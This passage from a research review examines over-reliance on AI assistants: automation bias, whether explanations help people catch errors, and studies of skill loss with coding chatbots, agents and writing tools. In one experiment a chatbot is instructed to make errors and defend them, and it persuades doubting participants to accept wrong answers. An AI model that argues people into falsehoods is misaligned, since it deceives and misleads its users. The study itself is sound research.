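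Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for harm, because a conversation rarely reveals what a person values. Their scale also misses many other reasons for doing something oneself. A student who has a chatbot do her statistics homework had a good reason to do it herself, but the scale gives help with technical tasks its lowest rating. Sharma and colleagues also don't count lost ability as harmful in itself. In their view, someone who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no worse off if he didn't need that skill to see the world accurately or act on his values.

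### Trust, frequent use, automation bias and cognitive offloading

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. A person may trust an assistant and still check its work, or distrust it and use its answer anyway because a deadline is close. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do when an assistant gives them wrong answers.

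Frequent use isn't over-reliance either. Someone who asks for fifty formulas a day and tests each one may accept fewer errors than someone who asks for one a month without testing it.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to give too much weight to an automated recommendation and to check it less. This is one reason people accept wrong output. Another is that a beginner may check an answer carefully but not know enough to see the mistake. Checking can also take so much work that people give up, and *A minimal dynamical model* reports that heavy demands for verification can increase automation bias.

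Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental work. Asking for finished work nearly always involves offloading, since people usually ask in order to save effort. Whether the person loses an ability as a result depends on whether they needed the practice, and people need little practice at remembering what to buy.

### Explanations can be wrong and believed

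An executive request needn't involve any of the three kinds of over-reliance. The shop manager can ask for the finished formula, test it and still remember how SUMIFS works, and she can have no reason to type the formula out herself. Instrumental requests look safer for both ability and delegation, because the person still does the task and so practises it. They offer much less protection against errors, because the explanation comes from the same assistant as the answer.

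Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of explanations on 308 US adults. Participants answered hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. People agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, and with 82.8% when an explanation was added. They said they would ask a follow-up question 27.6% of the time with an explanation, compared with 65.3% without one. Adding links to sources instead of an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68.2%.

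In this experiment, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%. They also raised agreement with wrong answers, but by less, so average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. On these figures, explanations would improve people's overall accuracy with any assistant that is right more than about 30% of the time. People did better when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did.

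Other experiments also provide little evidence that explanations help people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a fact-checking experiment in Warren's *Show me the evidence* (2026), people looked at the underlying evidence less often when they had an explanation to read, although they went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

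People who are trying to learn may be especially bad at spotting errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make some factual mistakes. The 177 participants had a textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the low scores suggest that most believed what they read. Some participants checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already knew, and beginners often know too little to notice a conflict.

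Explanations may not help people learn more than answers alone. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that explaining the correct answer did not reliably improve learning over just showing it, although participants rated the explanations as more effective.

### Two people and a hundred formulas

Suppose Ruth and Tomas each need 100 spreadsheet formulas, and they use an assistant that gets 90 right for each of them. Ruth asks for finished formulas and tests each one on a few rows where she already knows the total. She catches and fixes eight of the ten bad ones. Tomas asks how to build each formula, then follows the explanation to write it himself. He believes all 100 explanations, including the ten that are wrong.

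Before they started, each could write 70 out of 100 similar formulas correctly without help. Afterwards, Ruth can still write 70 and Tomas can write 78.

| Kind of over-reliance | Ruth | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong output | Accepts 2 of 10 errors | Accepts 10 of 10 errors |
| Losing ability | None lost: 70 before, 70 after | None lost: 70 before, 78 after |
| Delegating what one had reason to do, if the formulas are for a shop's accounts | None | None |
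| Delegating what one had reason to do, if they are exercises on a spreadsheet course | All 100 | None |

Ruth ends up with 98 working formulas and Tomas with 90. A researcher who looked only at their requests would probably call Ruth the over-reliant one, which would be wrong for the shop's accounts on every row of the table. On the course, though, she has skipped all the exercises. If other students who wrote the formulas without an assistant went from 70 to 80, she has also missed a gain of ten, and Tomas a gain of two.

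It is less obvious that Tomas over-relied at all, even though he accepted every error the assistant made. Suppose a researcher had made him write each formula alone first, and he had got right 64 of the 90 formulas that the assistant got right, and 6 of the 10 that it got wrong. In the other four, he made the same mistake as the assistant. By then following the assistant every time, he would have corrected all 26 of his mistakes where it was right, so his relative AI reliance would be 26/26, or 1. He would also have given up all six right answers that he should have kept, so his relative self-reliance would be 0/6, or 0.

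Tomas follows the assistant on all 32 formulas they disagree about, and it is right about 26 of them. If he can't tell which 26, this is the best he can do, and by Guo and colleagues' definition he isn't over-relying. If the formulas contain enough clues to reveal the assistant's six errors, a rational person would follow it on only 26 of the 32, or about 81%, so Tomas is over-relying.

### Signs of over-reliance in conversation

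An assistant usually can't detect its own errors, so researchers have looked for signs of over-reliance in people's behaviour. Liu and colleagues had 77 participants from two universities do three kinds of task with a chatbot instructed to make mistakes. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each attempt. The researchers planted a bad ranking in the first task, 11 altered facts in the second and 20 false details in the third.

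For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. All the scores therefore measure acceptance of wrong output. The study didn't test what participants could do afterwards. They also had little reason to plan the trip themselves, since they weren't going on it.

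The researchers recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, and used a program to group similar stretches of behaviour. It found 154 groups, of which 54 held up on data set aside for testing, and 18 of those were clearly associated with high or low over-reliance. In the trip task, people who kept many errors copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept few did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. Some participants began the summary or trip task by scrolling slowly through the instructions, which the researchers interpret as careful reading. This behaviour never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance.

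Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, then wrote and rewrote questions to the chatbot, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They doubted the answer, asked about it and accepted it anyway. One reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". From their messages alone, they would look like ideal instrumental help-seekers. Their mistake was to take their doubts to the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its errors.

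Another participant, who kept few errors, asked about conditions on the moon and how each item could be used, then ranked the items herself. So instrumental requests may sometimes help people avoid errors, especially when the assistant's facts are correct but its conclusion from them is wrong.

The signs are weaker evidence than they may seem. Pasting whole paragraphs into an itinerary also copies their errors, so in that task the sign and the score partly measure the same thing. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the 15-minute limit may have rushed people, and that the study has too little data to predict who will over-rely.

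Real conversations show a similar pattern on a larger scale, but there is no record of which answers were wrong. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, of which 12.3% produced something like a document or a piece of code. In those conversations, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to explain what they wanted, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They may have accepted more errors, or they may have checked the work elsewhere. Ruth, for example, tests every formula in her own spreadsheet, but would be counted as not checking.

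## Coding tools: what people can do after the code is written

Programming is well suited to tests of unaided performance because researchers can watch someone write a program with an AI assistant, then take the assistant away and see what the person can still do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such a test with 52 programmers, most of them freelancers or professionals. All had more than a year's experience with Python, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

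Shen and Tamkin gave a random half of the participants an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and would write the full solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs as fast as they could. One program printed the passing seconds while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a quiz on the Trio library without AI. They had to find bugs, work out what pieces of code did, and answer questions about the library's concepts.

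The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was d = 0.738, so the gap was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010).

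The biggest difference was in finding bugs. While they worked, the median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median AI user ran into one. Some of these errors were specific to Trio, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a task to finish, and the quiz covered the same ideas. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing such errors themselves. That is plausible, but the people without AI also spent more time writing code, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

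AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, objects that about half of them retyped some or all of the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. Without the retypers, he says, the AI users were 25% faster. Retyping didn't improve their quiz results either. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because several people without AI struggled with ordinary Python syntax. The lack of a clear speed gain probably has more to do with how these people worked than with any limit on how much time the assistant could save them.

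### Six ways of using one assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. The last column of the table below classifies the same groups by what their members asked for.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation: asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% | Executive |
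| Progressive AI reliance: began with a question or two, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% | Instrumental, then executive |
| Iterative AI debugging: kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% | Unclear |
| Generation then comprehension: got the code first, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% | Executive, then instrumental |
| Hybrid code-explanation: asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% | Both at once |
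| Conceptual inquiry: asked only about ideas and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% | Instrumental |

The groups include 24 of the 26 AI users. Their average score, weighted by group size, is 51%, close to the average for everyone who had AI.

The two patterns that are easiest to classify as executive or instrumental had the results Nelson-Le Gall would have expected. People who only asked for code scored 39%, while people who only asked about ideas scored 65%, almost as high as those who had no AI. The people who asked about ideas were also the second fastest group, and though they ran into many errors, they fixed them without the assistant.

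The two people who scored 86% opened with the same request as the four who scored 39%, so anyone who classified their first messages would have called all six executive help-seekers. But the two high scorers asked questions once they had the code. The three people who asked for code and an explanation together also got finished work, and they scored 68%. Together, these five people averaged 75%, compared with 67% for programmers who wrote everything themselves. Five people are far too few to show that getting the code first is better than writing it, and the 86% could simply reflect two strong programmers. Still, receiving finished code probably didn't prevent these five from learning, since they seem to have used it as a worked example.

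The debugging group is awkward for the opposite reason, because its members didn't ask for the whole program. Someone who writes "Does that look right?" is asking for less help than someone who requests code, and out of context the message might pass for careful instrumental help-seeking. Yet this group was the slowest and scored the lowest, at 24%. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to members relying on the assistant to solve each problem without trying to clear up their own confusion. That makes their intention executive by Nelson-Le Gall's definition, though an observer would have to watch them work to know it.

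The debugging group's label is also odd. Its members sent between 5 and 15 queries each, or at least 20 in total, but Shen and Tamkin counted only nine debugging queries among all the AI users, so most of the group's queries must have been about something else. Nobody assigned people to these patterns, so a selection effect could explain much of the 24%, because a programmer who is lost will ask for more fixes and also do badly on the quiz. Anthropic likewise describes the patterns only as associations.

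### What students remember two days later

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment took the quiz right after a short task using a library most of them had no reason to care about. Perhaps the difference would have faded within a day or two. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested recall at the end of the session and again 48 hours later.

In their experiment, 55 computing students, mostly novices, had 30 minutes to complete three unfinished C programs. Twenty-nine used ChatGPT-4.5, and 26 used Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89% on automated tests compared with 69% for the Google group. They then did worse on ten open questions about the tasks, scoring 41% compared with 53%. Two days later, the scores had barely changed, at 39% and 52%.

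For one question, students had to recall any line of code from their own work. Right after the session, 85% of the students who worked without AI recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. After two days, 41% of the ChatGPT users couldn't recall even part of a line, compared with 4% of the others.

This question is a little unfair, because a student who pasted a line has less reason to remember it than one who spent five minutes getting it to work. The quiz also mixed details of the students' own programs with general ideas about programming, and didn't ask them to write anything new. A student might forget the program and still be able to write another. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier study of people learning Python, in which AI improved their coding without significantly affecting what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

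Time may explain part of the gap. Students with ChatGPT spent 16.4 minutes on the three tasks, compared with 24.1 minutes for the others. For someone who wants to learn, a fairer comparison might give the ChatGPT users the remaining time, roughly eight minutes, to study the code they received, though most people with homework to finish would probably spend it on something else.

*Help-Seeking Behaviors in Artificial Intelligence* (Fudge, 2026), a Syracuse University dissertation, covers a longer period. Fudge classified 1,024 sessions that 87 novice programmers had with a course chatbot as either task-completion or learning-oriented. Students with more task-completion sessions tended to do worse on the midterm exam and gain less in computational literacy, while those with more learning-oriented sessions tended to do better on the exam. Total use was an unreliable guide to success. For example,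 a student with fifteen task-completion sessions and five learning-oriented ones would have the same total as a student with the reverse.

One advantage of classifying a whole session instead of a single message is that a student who asks for a program and then spends ten minutes asking how it works could count as learning-oriented. The two highest scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment probably would. But students who were already struggling may have had more assignments to rescue, so the selection effect could also explain some of this result.

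Fudge also ran a randomized trial in which 39 students had a chatbot that took the course context into account and 48 were controls. The chatbot significantly improved performance when he controlled for how students used it. This is weaker evidence than a plain comparison of the two groups, because the kind of chatbot students had may have changed how they used it. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust their results for time on the task for the same reason.

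### When an agent writes the code

A developer who wants to let customers reset their passwords on a website might ask a chatbot, one question at a time, how to create a secure link, where to store it, how to email it, and why it expires too early. To fit each answer into her code, she has to understand it at least well enough to know where it goes. A coding agent can do the whole job from one instruction, reading the files, changing several of them, running the tests and reporting back. She can still ask why the link expires after an hour, but she doesn't need to know that to finish the job.

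Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did. Some of their participants spent several minutes writing a single query while rereading the instructions, and probably learned something from the effort. Using an agent requires much less of that effort.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, compared the two kinds of help. They had 54 computing students build a small web game, a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board, with one of two assistants based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code, gave generic snippets of at most five lines, and declined to do more. The study is a better test of executive against instrumental help than Shen and Tamkin's six patterns because the researchers randomly assigned each student one kind of help.

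Students with the agent produced more complete games in less time. They sent 5.8 prompts on average, compared with 11.6 for the chatbot group. Everyone then answered twelve questions about their own code. Averaged over the four types of question, the agent group got about 67% right and the chatbot group about 84%. When students had to pick out which of two equivalent snippets came from their own program, the chatbot group was right 96% of the time and the agent group 59%, where guessing would give 50%. The agent group also did worse at saying what a piece of code was for (63% compared with 86%). But the groups scored almost the same, 74% and 75%, on questions about how changing a line would affect the game.

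Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, and this time everyone used the chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues explain this by two effects that roughly cancelled out. The agent's users had better code to build on, but they understood it less well. Among students whose first versions were equally complete, those who had used the chatbot for that version did better.

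Here too, students' requests were a poor guide to their understanding. Among agent users, those who ever asked for an explanation of the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, the lowest of four overlapping groups. Those who sometimes translated the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74%, the highest. This seems to reverse Shen and Tamkin's result, but it is based on about seven requests from six students. Balepur and colleagues' example of a request for explanation, "First, explain the whole project", is also very different from asking why a particular line works.

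How students reviewed the agent's work also seems to have mattered. Those who sometimes accepted its changes one file at a time averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who sometimes let changes through automatically. The students who accepted changes by file also knew more about web programming to begin with, which could explain some of the difference. Their average was still lower than the chatbot group's.

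Poor understanding of code may hurt novices more when the next task is harder. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), 78 students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps built software with a web framework that was new to them. Some had no AI, some used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and some had to explain its code before they could add it to their project. Both AI groups built better software than the group without AI, with no significant difference between the two. Participants then had 30 minutes to complete a maintenance task without AI. Of those who had used AI freely, 77% failed, compared with 39% of those who had explained the code. Both groups had received finished code from the same model, so most of the difference presumably came from what they did after receiving it.

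### How experienced developers delegate and check

Experienced developers choose which tasks to give AI, often for sensible reasons, whereas students in an experiment have little choice about their tools and no stake in the program afterwards. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig interviewed 33 students, academics and professional developers for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Eleven were more comfortable giving AI a task when it was simple, non-critical or easy to check. Seven avoided AI for hobby projects or when learning something new. Another seven asked for small pieces of code at a time. The same person may therefore make executive requests at work and none on a hobby project.

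Agents make it harder to say what counts as a request. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, uses the delegated workflow as its unit of analysis instead of the conversation. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers supervising agents on their own projects. The developers planned the work, watched the agent, waited, reviewed the result, corrected the agent, fixed some things by hand, and updated instructions for next time. They did only some of this through prompts. In a separate analysis of online discussions, Park and colleagues found that developers had to work throughout the process to understand what the agent had done, and that some handed part of the supervision to other agents.

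Standing instructions remove still more requests from the record. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed another 14 or so at work. These developers put their plans and conventions into files that the agent reads automatically. A developer who once asked for an explanation of every change could put that request in such a file and never type it again. A researcher counting that developer's prompts would no longer see those instrumental requests, even though the developer might be reading more explanations than before.

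Using an agent doesn't always reduce the number of prompts, though. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used an agent to add features to a golf application with about 67,000 lines of code. They sent 380 prompts in all, an average of 38 each, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. Afterwards, they explained how they had worked and how their code worked, and their explanations were scored out of 14.

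One developer passed 112 of the 136 automated tests but scored 0 for understanding, and admitted, "I didn't really look at any files." About a quarter of this developer's prompts asked the agent to inspect or explain something, and nearly 30% asked it to check its work, so the prompts alone would have suggested an inquisitive and careful person. Another developer passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. The other eight were either above the middle of the group on both measures or below it on both, so working code and understanding usually went together in this small sample.

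Developers could apparently understand the code without reading much of it. Four developers passed most of the tests and explained their work well, yet they spent an average of 1.5% of their time looking at source code. They spent about a quarter of their time watching the agent work, and they often tried out the application themselves. Developers with low understanding asked the agent to check its work in 21.9% of their prompts, compared with 15.2% for those with high understanding. With ten people, that difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat a request for checking as evidence that the person checked anything.

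*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals, also in Bangladesh, and found that 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-generated code. Manual review, reported by 78.1%, was more common than automated testing. But in the survey by Latif and colleagues, 99.1% had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards.

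Both surveys can easily be right. Almost any developer who has worked with colleagues has approved one of their bugs too, and a figure for whether something has ever happened doesn't measure how often it happens. Latif and colleagues found that developers who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Seniority didn't predict how well developers understood the code, but they understood it better when they had written it themselves or when it followed their team's conventions. If that holds elsewhere, a team could make delegated code easier to understand by having the agent follow those conventions.

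### Whether anyone will need the skill

Goedecke accepts that people learn less when AI writes their code, but he doubts that this is reason enough to avoid it. Companies pay software engineers to deliver working software, and an engineer who refuses a much faster method is worse at the job, even if she learns more. He also points out that people who learn less from each task may complete more tasks. If AI users learned 75% as much per task as non-users, they would learn the same amount overall by completing a third more tasks in the same time.

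Shen and Tamkin's figures allow a rough test of this. People who fully delegated took 19.5 minutes and those without AI took about 25, so the delegators could do about 28% more tasks in the same time. If quiz scores measured the amount learned, the delegators' score of 39 would become 39 × 1.28, or about 50, compared with 67 for people without AI, so the extra speed wouldn't have made up for the loss. This estimate is crude, since people can guess some answers and two tasks may teach the same thing. A current agent would also be much faster than a 2024 chatbot, which helps Goedecke's case by letting people do more tasks, but they might learn even less from each one.

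Long-term evidence is scarce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It searches their practice records for a "signature" that might show whether they use AI to replace practice or to add to it. A stronger signature was associated with slower growth in skill, but not among users on the rosters of two elite international contests. Among newer users who reached the university contest, a larger shift towards the signature was associated with better performance without AI. Perhaps the contest selects for people who use AI to practise more rather than less. If so, the same pattern in the records could be harmful for some people and harmless for others, and an average over everyone would be misleading.

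The usual argument that people will still need these skills is that they have to check what AI writes. Shen and Tamkin focused their quiz on the skills they considered most important for overseeing AI-written code. AI users fell furthest behind in finding bugs, the skill on the quiz they would need most if programmers stop writing code and start supervising it.

Oertel and colleagues tested this more directly, with 35 participants. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat assistant, and read the description of a third without writing it. The researchers then planted four bugs in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made version of the third. Participants looked for the bugs by reading the code, without running it or using AI. They found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written alone, 80% in code they had written with AI, and 66.9% in code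 they had never seen. Each person worked under all three conditions, so differences in ability between groups can't explain the result. Average time per bug was 37 seconds in their own code, 60 in the AI-assisted code and 109 in the unseen code, though the difference between the first two was only just significant (p = 0.043).

Participants who kept more of the assistant's code took longer to find each bug, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. One submitted the code as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

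The experiment used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that usually needed help with one of the three tasks. A better model might leave people with less to do, so that they understand less, or it might write code that is easier to follow because it is closer to what they expected. A better model can also find bugs itself. The developer who passed 112 tests with no understanding of the code had left most of the checking to the agent, and judged by those tests, this worked. The need to check code is a much weaker reason for people to understand it when tests cover everything that matters, or when a second agent reliably catches the first one's mistakes. It is the strongest reason when the agent gets stuck, when nobody has thought to write a test, or when a person is responsible for the result.

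Oertel's participants took about 14 and a half minutes to write a program with AI and nearly 25 minutes to write one alone. After using AI, they spent half a minute longer looking for bugs and missed about one more bug in every twelve. Most people would accept that for a script that renames holiday photos, but in a script that pays salaries, a single missed bug could easily do more harm than saving ten minutes is worth.

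## Writing tools: when the finished text is also the exercise

A program that renames holiday photos works equally well whoever wrote it, and its owner can check it by looking in the folder. Some writing is like this. The secretary of a residents' association who has to tell forty households that the water will be off on Thursday already knows everything the notice will contain, so she loses nothing if a chatbot writes it. But suppose the association has also asked her for a page on whether to sell its shared garden to a developer. She starts out in favour of selling, finds in the third paragraph that she can't explain where the children would play, and finishes against. If she had asked a chatbot to make the case for selling, she would have had a good page and kept an opinion that writing it herself would have changed.

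A pupil who copies the answer to a dice problem misses some practice but gets the same answer she would have worked out herself. The secretary, by contrast, had no answer until she wrote the page. *Good Prompts are Sufficient to Produce Good Written Products* (2026), a book chapter on advice about prompting, objects to treating writing as a technical problem because students who do so may skip the work of developing their thoughts. That objection applies to the garden page but hardly at all to the notice about the water.

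Some writing is valuable almost entirely as an exercise. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) is about gratitude writing, in which people write about what they are thankful for, partly because it may benefit them. A chatbot could write a thank-you letter that delights the recipient, but the sender would probably not get much from it. According to the paper, researchers have rarely tested whether help with ideas and help with the text affect the psychological benefits differently.

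### From correcting spelling to writing the whole page

An assistant could help the secretary with her garden page in at least five ways.

| Help | What the assistant does | What the secretary still does |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting | Fixes "recieve" and adds a missing comma | Everything else |
| Rewording | Turns her clumsy sentences into smooth ones | Decides what to say, and checks that the new sentences still say it |
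| Commenting | Points out that she hasn't mentioned the children | Decides whether that matters, and rewrites the page |
| Outlining | Lists four arguments and puts them in order | Writes the sentences, perhaps judging the arguments as she goes |
| Drafting | Writes the page | Reads it, if she chooses to |

The amount of text an assistant produces is a poor guide to how much of the writer's thinking it takes over. When it writes a sixty-word outline, it decides which arguments matter, but it may reword a six-hundred-word page without changing any of the writer's arguments.

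Nelson-Le Gall defined executive help-seeking as wanting someone else to solve a problem, but writing a page involves several problems: spelling the words, phrasing the sentences, ordering the arguments and deciding what to think. A request to fix the spelling is executive, but few people would call it over-reliance unless the writer was trying to learn to spell. It therefore makes more sense to ask which problems the writer handed over, and whether she had a reason to solve them herself, than to label the whole request.

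In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people finished argumentative essays faster when ChatGPT generated content for them, but its editing help had no clear effect on their time. Both kinds of help reduced grammar and spelling mistakes, and neither clearly changed the essays' coherence.

A pilot study suggests that the kind of AI help writers get may also affect their confidence. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Korean undergraduates help with ideas, with sentences, with the whole process, or no help, and measured their self-efficacy, or belief that they can write well. Self-efficacy was high and rising among students who had help with ideas. It was high and steady among those who had help with the whole process, but they also showed signs of feeling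 less ownership of their essays. It fell among those who had help only with sentences, perhaps because it is discouraging to watch a machine improve every sentence you write. The findings are exploratory, and confidence isn't the same as ability. A student may lose confidence because she has learned that her sentences were worse than she thought.

Help with ideas can still backfire if the writer contributes none of her own. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns managers that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages can lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that stronger writers may suffer more.

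Many people write a draft and ask the assistant to rewrite it. About two thirds of the writing requests in an analysis of over a million ChatGPT conversations asked for changes to existing text. If the secretary writes her page, changes her mind about the garden, and then asks for a smoother version, she has done the thinking and delegated only the phrasing. If she compares the two versions to see why the new one reads better, she may also learn something about phrasing. But a rewrite can also change the thought. "I don't think we should sell this year" may come back as "We should not sell", which commits her to more than she meant.

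A second-language writer often has the ideas and lacks only the phrasing. For example, a Brazilian nurse in Dublin who could explain in Portuguese exactly how a patient's drip came loose might ask a chatbot to put her rough English report into natural English. On the ward, this helps other people understand what happened. In an evening class, it would skip the exercise. If she expects to write such reports for ten years, she also has some reason to learn the phrases, and could ask the chatbot to explain its changes. She is less able than a native speaker to check them. If the chatbot changes "came loose" to "had been left loose", she may not notice that the report now blames a colleague. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Distributed agency in AI-assisted L2 writing*, studied Taiwanese university students writing in English and concluded that how they shared the work with AI could either support or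 constrain their engagement.

Asking for the whole draft hands over the most work, even when the writer intends to review it carefully. *Procedural Collapse* (2026) argues that a person writing alone works in stages, sketching a structure, drafting a paragraph, noticing that it doesn't fit, and revising. A finished draft makes her judge the structure, claims and wording all at once, which is hard enough that she may start skimming. The paper predicts that engagement will fall as the demands on working memory rise, however motivated the writer is. If so, the secretary could ask for a draft as a starting point for her own thinking and end up approving it. This should matter less for short texts, such as a notice about the water, which anyone can hold in mind.

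### What writers ask assistants and tutors

Writers who are allowed to ask AI for a whole text often ask for something else. Sørhaug, in *Prompting for Scaffolding*, sorted 895 prompts from 108 Norwegian school pupils who used educational chatbots for writing assignments. The pupils asked for information, help with structure, examples, new content and feedback, and followed up on answers they hadn't understood. Petrova (2026) reports in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* that college students with permission and guidance to use AI mostly used it for brainstorming and research instead of having it write their essays. This may not be restraint, because a student who brainstorms with a chatbot before having any ideas of her own has handed over some of the thinking, even though she types every word of the essay.

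Requests for finished text and requests for understanding can also go together. *Tracing GenAI Literacy* (2026) examined which kinds of prompts students tended to send close together. Students who knew more about AI often combined requests to improve their text with questions to clarify a concept, while those who knew less tended to combine commands to generate text with factual or challenging questions. The findings are preliminary, but a researcher who counted every request for improved text as executive help-seeking would miss the questions that came with it.

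*Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions improves writing performance* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the questions that learners asked a chatbot during a writing task with those that other learners asked a human tutor online. The chatbot users asked significantly more questions. They mostly asked single, direct questions about concepts and how to do things. Learners with the tutor had longer exchanges and tended to ask indirectly for feedback on their work. Learners whose questions more closely resembled those typical of the chatbot group performed better on the writing task.

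Both groups' typical questions could be instrumental. A writer who asks "What does scaffolding mean in teaching?" is seeking knowledge she needs, and one who says "I wasn't sure about my second paragraph" is seeking comments on work she has already done. So the differences between the groups don't match the distinction between executive and instrumental help. Cheng and colleagues think people may be less reluctant to admit to a chatbot that they don't know something, which would explain the directness. The link with performance is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned learners to ask direct questions, and more capable writers may know better what to ask. Performance also means the quality of the text they wrote with help, so the study doesn't show that direct questions made anyone a better writer.

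Other comparisons of AI with human teachers find similar differences in conversation. *From Bots to Mentors* analysed 2,018 dialogues from 66 Chinese undergraduates and found that those with AI were efficient but narrow. Vinyard and Schnitzler (2026), in *LLMs Generate Answers, Writing Tutors Ask Questions*, describe back-and-forth questioning as central to a session at a university writing centre. A tutor might ask the secretary where the children would play before she had thought of it herself, whereas she would probably have to request such questions from a chatbot.

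### A better essay after an hour with ChatGPT

Most experiments on AI and writing measure one or more of four things: the quality of the finished text, whether writers can remember it, whether they feel it is theirs, and how well they later write alone. Quality matters most when people want the text itself. Memory and ownership may matter if writers have to defend the text or if someone wanted to hear from them in particular. Only the last measure directly tests whether writers lost an ability by asking for finished text, and the fewest experiments include it.

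Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, measured essay quality and what students knew about the subject. The 117 university students, all writing in English as a second language, had two hours to read about AI and two approaches to teaching, and to write an essay on education in 2035. They then had an hour to revise it. The researchers randomly assigned 35 students to revise with ChatGPT, 25 with an expert in academic writing over live chat, 27 with programs that checked grammar, style, originality and structure, and 30 alone.

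Students with ChatGPT improved their essays by about two points more than any other group, including those who had the expert. But the groups did equally well on a ten-question test about AI in education, and on another about AI in healthcare, which measured whether they could apply what they had learned to a new subject.

Fan and colleagues suspect "metacognitive laziness", in which learners leave planning, checking and judging to the AI. In click and keystroke records, students with ChatGPT kept switching between the chatbot and the essay, and read the source material less than students who revised alone. But students with the human expert also read less. Students with ChatGPT planned and monitored their work about as often as the unaided students, and looked at the instructions and scoring guide more often. The researchers acknowledge that they had no established measure of laziness. *Distinguishing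 performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) describes the experiment as a sign of what frequent use can do, although these students had ChatGPT for only an hour.

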